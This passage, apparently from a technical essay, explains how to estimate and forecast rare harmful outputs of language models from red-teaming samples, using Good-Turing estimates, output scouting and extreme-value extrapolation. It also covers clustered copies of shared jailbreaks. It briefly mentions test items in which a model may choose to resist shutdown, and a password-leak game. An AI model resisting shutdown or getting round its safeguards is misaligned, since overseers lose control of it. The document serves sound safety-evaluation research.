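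The estimate doesn't determine how many types remain. The 1.2% could consist of 12 types that each occur once in a thousand outputs, or 12,000 types that each occur once in a million. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of at least 0.35 percentage points in this example. A general bound for independent samples, quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), is far too loose for rare harms because it allows up to a 5% chance that the unseen probability after 1,000 draws exceeds its expected value by 5.5 percentage points.

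Near-duplicates can make the estimate too low. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are really 500 independent outputs, each followed by a slightly reworded copy. If 12 failure types appear once among the 500 originals, the correct estimate is 12/500, or 2.4%. But in the full set each of those types appears twice, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. If only half of the originals had copies, about six singletons would remain among 750 outputs, giving an estimate of 0.8%. A trained attacker produces near-duplicates whenever it repeats an attack that worked, and a Metropolis-Hastings chain produces exact copies whenever it rejects a move.

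*Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* found a related problem in ordinary text. The Good-Turing estimate was not fully accurate for word sequences that hadn't appeared before, probably because words occur in clumps and successive sequences aren't independent.

Once the attacker is frozen, new samples from it are independent, even if they look alike. A small Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample reveals a new type of failure is then correct, but only for that attacker. An attacker that nearly always uses one pattern has little chance of finding a new type, even if another attacker might find several in an hour.

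The result also depends on what counts as a type. If every wording is its own type, nearly every failure is a singleton and the estimate approaches the whole attack success rate. False alarms also inflate the estimate. A judge that flags 1% of harmless outputs will produce about ten false alarms in 1,000, and if each looks like a new kind of failure, they could account for ten of the 12 singletons.

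### What a search can prove

A search can prove that a failure exists without any of these conditions. If a person confirms that one output from the tested model at its normal settings is harmful, the harm rate for that prompt is above zero, whether the prompt came from a trained attacker, a chain that never mixed or a tester's guess. Perez and colleagues found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data, and their chatbot also gave out real people's phone numbers. Developers can act on such failures without knowing how often they occur. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates.

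An unsuccessful search proves much less. An attacker that has settled on one pattern can make a million more attempts without testing anything new.

In *Output Scouting*, Bell and Fonseca (2024) searched a model's answers to a fixed prompt instead of searching for prompts. Their method samples answers at varying temperatures and records how probable each answer is at the model's normal settings. After each answer, it updates a curve relating temperature to this probability, then picks the next temperature so that the collected answers follow a chosen spread of probabilities. An auditor can ask for mostly improbable answers or for an even spread.

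They asked two models six yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is all right to ignore a court summons. Answering "yes" to any of them could do serious harm. For each question and model, they compared 1,000 answers from the search, which mostly targeted improbable answers, with 1,000 ordinary samples.

| Harmful answers per 1,000 | Llama 3 8B, search | Llama 3 8B, ordinary | Mistral 7B, search | Mistral 7B, ordinary |
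|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a court summons | 28 | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| Selling all shares in one company | 3 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Using a very weak password | 20 | 3 | 34 | 0 |
| Putting chemical waste in the trash | 31 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller | 30 | 17 | 64 | 5 |
| Firing an employee for being pregnant | 43 | 0 | 43 | 0 |

The search found harmful answers in all 12 cases, while ordinary sampling found them in only five. Only the counts from ordinary sampling can be used to estimate harm rates, because the search's counts depend on the temperatures it selected. For the painkiller question, Llama gave 17 harmful answers under ordinary sampling, a rate of 1.7% with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 2.7%. The 30 harmful answers from the search don't give a comparable estimate.

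Bell and Fonseca report average probabilities per token (geometric means), which make answers of different lengths comparable but aren't harm rates either. A 30-token answer with an average of 0.6, close to the highest they found for a harmful answer in the search, has a total probability of 0.6^30, or about 2 in 10 million. The prompt's harm rate is the sum of the total probabilities of all harmful answers, so the total for one harmful answer is a lower bound on the rate. This bound is usually very weak, because the same bad advice can be worded in an enormous number of ways.

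For the question about firing a pregnant employee, the 43 harmful answers from each model prove that the failure exists. The 1,000 ordinary samples were all harmless, which puts its rate below about 0.3%. An auditor could narrow that range by reweighting the search results, but Bell and Fonseca don't attempt this. They also discarded unintelligible answers before the analysis, and a reweighted estimate would need to include them.

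## Forecasting deployment failures from a small set of prompts

Even if evaluators knew the exact harm rate of every tested prompt, they would not know how the model will respond to untested ones. Jones and colleagues try to forecast this from elicitation probabilities, their name for the harm rates of single prompts. They extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test set to the most dangerous one in a much larger deployment.

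The worst prompt matters because elicitation probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose that 999,999 of a million prompts each have a one-in-a-billion chance of eliciting a harmful output, and the remaining prompt has a 50% chance. If the model responds once to each prompt, the 999,999 prompts together produce 0.001 harmful outputs on average, and the remaining prompt produces 0.5. A test of 1,000 random prompts from this set would miss the dangerous one 99.9% of the time.

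No method could foresee that prompt, because the other prompts give no indication of it. Forecasting is possible only if risk rises gradually across the most dangerous prompts, so that the worst tested ones indicate how dangerous the untested ones can get.

### Extending the line

The method has five steps:

1. Draw test prompts from the distribution expected in deployment and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
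2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S, the share of all prompts that score higher than each. For 1,000 test prompts, S is about 1/1,000 at the highest score and 10/1,000 at the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert it back to a probability. (Jones and colleagues print this formula with the sign of b reversed.)

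The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel, ln S falls in a straight line at high scores. The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores belong to this family, but Jones and colleagues assume that they do, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

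A straight line means that ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the highest elicitation probability is 10^−4, the tenth highest is 10^−8, and the other eight lie on the line between them. The exponent halves from −8 to −4 over a tenfold change in rarity, so the forecast halves it again for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

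| Number of prompts | Score ψ | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 10^−8 | measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 10^−4 | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% | forecast |

Sampling one output from each of the 1,000 test prompts would produce a harmful output in about one test in 8,600. For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the same line implies roughly a 36% chance of at least one harmful output. Ten of the 100,000 prompts would account for about three quarters of the expected harmful outputs.

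### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse such tasks wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers divided these into test and deployment sets and measured how likely four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both) were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. A fixed sentence is convenient because its probability can be computed from the model's token probabilities, without sampling.

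A second experiment used about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The baseline in both experiments fitted a normal curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

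| Forecast quantity | Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Line through top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts likely to elicit a key word from it | 100 to 1,000 | all generated prompts | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one output with the sentence | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
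| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The line did better throughout, but some of its forecasts in the first row were still very bad. It came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For the average error to be 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses may not matter in practice, because a fixed sentence is usually so improbable that the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02. The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude as the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts.

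Forecasts of the harmful sentence's highest probability were too low 34% of the time with the line and 72% with the normal curve. The line therefore usually erred on the side of caution, but about a third of its forecasts would still have given false reassurance.

In the most realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer containing the key word, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. They sampled 100 outputs, and sometimes 500, for each of 10,000 prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest probability seen in the test. When no test prompt reached 50% but a deployment prompt did, 75% of forecasts were correctly above 50%.

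None of these deployments was more than about a thousand times larger than its test set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has measured the error for an extrapolation that large.

### Real prompts and bent tails

The prompts in those tests were synthetic, and all the prompts about a substance came from the same instructions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tests the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

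For four sizes of the Qwen3 model, forecasts from 44 prompts to 891, only about 20 times as many, had typical errors of 1.1 to 2.6 orders of magnitude. This is a harsher test than Jones and colleagues ran, because the ten highest of 44 scores make up almost a quarter of the test set and hardly count as a tail. Still, it shows that the method can fail badly on natural prompts when the test set is small.

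Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out where the error comes from. One source is chance variation in the test set. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but its true rarity varies between test sets and, on a logarithmic scale, is greater than that on average. The fitted scores therefore rise too fast, and the forecast tends to be too high. This probably explains why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

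Another part of the error comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast is too low if the highest scores climb faster than the line, and too high if they level off. With one small Qwen3 model and a larger pool of toxic or flagged WildChat prompts, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were on average too low when made from 1,000 test prompts and slightly too high when made from 5,000. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same margin.

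The most dangerous error comes from a kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one deployment prompt in 10,000 in the worked example used a trick that succeeds half the time, a test set of 1,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of containing none of these. The test scores could then lie on a perfectly straight line, and that line would still forecast a 10% chance of harmful output for the worst of 100,000 prompts. But about ten of those prompts would use the trick, and the chance of at least one harmful output would be above 99% instead of 36%.

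Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune it on many simulated pairs of test and deployment sets until the line predicts the deployment scores well. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

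An earlier attempt on the toxic prompts improved the forecasts but ruined the models, which answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. The method also needs deployment-sized sets of prompts during training, including the rare kinds of prompt that make forecasts fail. It is most useful to a developer who expects to make many forecasts about similar prompts.

### When users change

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They suggest approximating this with past traffic or a small beta test, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a new model and users find new uses for it. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum broke this assumption by putting only the mildest family of attacks in the test set and the others in the deployment set. The squared forecast error of the original model rose 4.5-fold.

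*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measures the effect of such shifts on OpenAI's production models. The new model continues conversations that users began with an earlier model, and the share of continuations that show a behaviour is the forecast rate for that behaviour. This method estimates how often known behaviours occur and doesn't extrapolate to unseen extremes. The paper compares forecasts with production rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the GPT-5.4 forecast was made without knowledge of the outcome.

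The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed. Among categories whose production rate changed at least 1.5-fold, it beat a test on deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4 cases and the assumption that the previous model's rate would continue in 8 of 11. For smaller changes, it beat them in only 2 of 5 and 3 of 9 cases, respectively. The counts are small, but it makes sense that the old rate is hard to beat when little has changed.

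After release, an evaluator can split the forecast error into two parts. Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 2 of 100,000 continuations of GPT-5.2's conversations, in 3 of 100,000 continuations of its own conversations, and in 6 of 100,000 real responses. The factor of 1.5 between the first two rates comes from the change in conversations, and the factor of 2 between the last two comes from differences between the simulation and the real product. Before release, the evaluator has only the first rate and has to guess both factors from earlier models.

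### Copied and trending prompts

The forecast also treats the prompts as independent draws, but people copy prompts from one another. Dangerous prompts therefore arrive in clusters, which leaves fewer separate chances for a very dangerous one to appear.

The extremal index, θ, measures this clustering. It lies between 0 and 1, and *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) describes it as the reciprocal of the expected size of a cluster of extreme values. If dangerous prompts arrive in groups of 20 on average, θ is 1/20, or 0.05. When a share s of prompts lies above some danger level, the chance that none of n prompts does is approximately

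(1 − s)^(θ × n).

Therefore, n clustered prompts are only as useful for finding the maximum as θ × n independent ones. For example, a set of a million prompts might contain, on average, one dangerous prompt per 100,000.

| | Independent prompts | Groups of 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected dangerous prompts | 10 | 10 |
| Expected separate groups | 10 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no dangerous prompt | 0.005% | 61% |
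| Average number if there are any | 10 | 25 |

As in the two-state chain of safe and harmful outputs, clustering makes an incident-free month more likely without lowering the average rate of incidents. Such a month is therefore much weaker evidence of a low rate than it would be if the prompts were independent.

In the worked example, 100,000 deployment prompts with θ = 0.05 count as 5,000 independent ones, which lowers the forecast for the worst prompt from 10% to 0.34%. The expected number of harmful outputs doesn't fall, because any dangerous prompt that appears will be sent about 20 times.

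Duplicate prompts in the test set can also make it impossible to fit a line. If 1,000 logged prompts are really 50 prompts sent 20 times each, the ten highest scores all belong to the same prompt. Keeping one copy of each prompt avoids this, but the forecast must then use the number of distinct prompts expected in deployment, which is 5,000 in this example.

Near-copies can also make a forecast look better tested than it is. Angell and colleagues used their per-prompt estimates to predict the worst case on unseen prompts. They took the share of test prompts below a chosen danger level and raised it to the power n, the formula above with θ = 1. The predictions were close to the observed values, but the data came from their paraphrase experiment. The 25 wordings of each request were split at random, 30% for testing and 70% for deployment. The chance that all 25 would land in the deployment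 set is about 0.01%, so nearly every request also appeared in the test set. The result shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of known requests. Testing whether it can predict the risk from new requests would require keeping all wordings of a request on the same side of the split.

Ferreira (2018) notes in *Analysis of estimation methods for the extremal index* that estimates of θ depend on the chosen danger threshold and on either a rule for grouping extreme values or a block size. Suppose dangerous prompts arrive at positions 10, 12, 13, 400 and 405 in a log. Grouping those less than 50 positions apart puts the five prompts in two clusters, so θ is 2/5, or 0.4. Grouping only those less than 3 apart gives three clusters and a θ of 0.6. In busy traffic, thousands of unrelated prompts can separate two copies of a prompt, so grouping by similar wording makes more sense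 than grouping by position.

The copying rate of ordinary prompts is also a poor guide to θ, which depends on how often the most dangerous prompts are copied, because people share jailbreaks that work. A jailbreak that one user sent last month may be sent 10,000 times the day after someone posts it on a forum. The extremal index can't correct for that, because the formula assumes that the share of dangerous prompts stays constant. A trending jailbreak raises that share, so it shifts the distribution of prompts as well as making them more correlated.

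### Errors in each prompt's own probability

Inaccurate elicitation probabilities can make a forecast wrong even with independent prompts and stable users. The method uses only the ten highest estimates, and when these come from repeated sampling, they tend to belong to prompts that happened to produce more harmful outputs than expected from their true rates.

Suppose all 1,000 test prompts have a true elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and the evaluator samples 100 outputs from each. By chance, the ten highest estimates might typically be one of 6%, two of 5% and seven of 4%. The line through these points gives a forecast of about 13% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, although every prompt in the deployment has a probability of 1%.

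Jones and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment can't rule out this bias. They also estimated the deployment prompts' probabilities by sampling, so luck inflated the highest estimate there too, and an inflated forecast could still match it.

Sampling a few thousand fresh outputs from each of the top ten prompts would remove most of the bias. In the example, all ten estimates and the forecast would fall to about 1%. Importance sampling can give more precise estimates for prompts with much lower probabilities, and Dorman and colleagues suggest combining their single-prompt estimates with this kind of extrapolation, though they haven't tested it. But as with repeated answers on a benchmark, more outputs can't replace more prompts. Sending 50 prompts 20 times each still gives only 50 points from which to forecast the tail.
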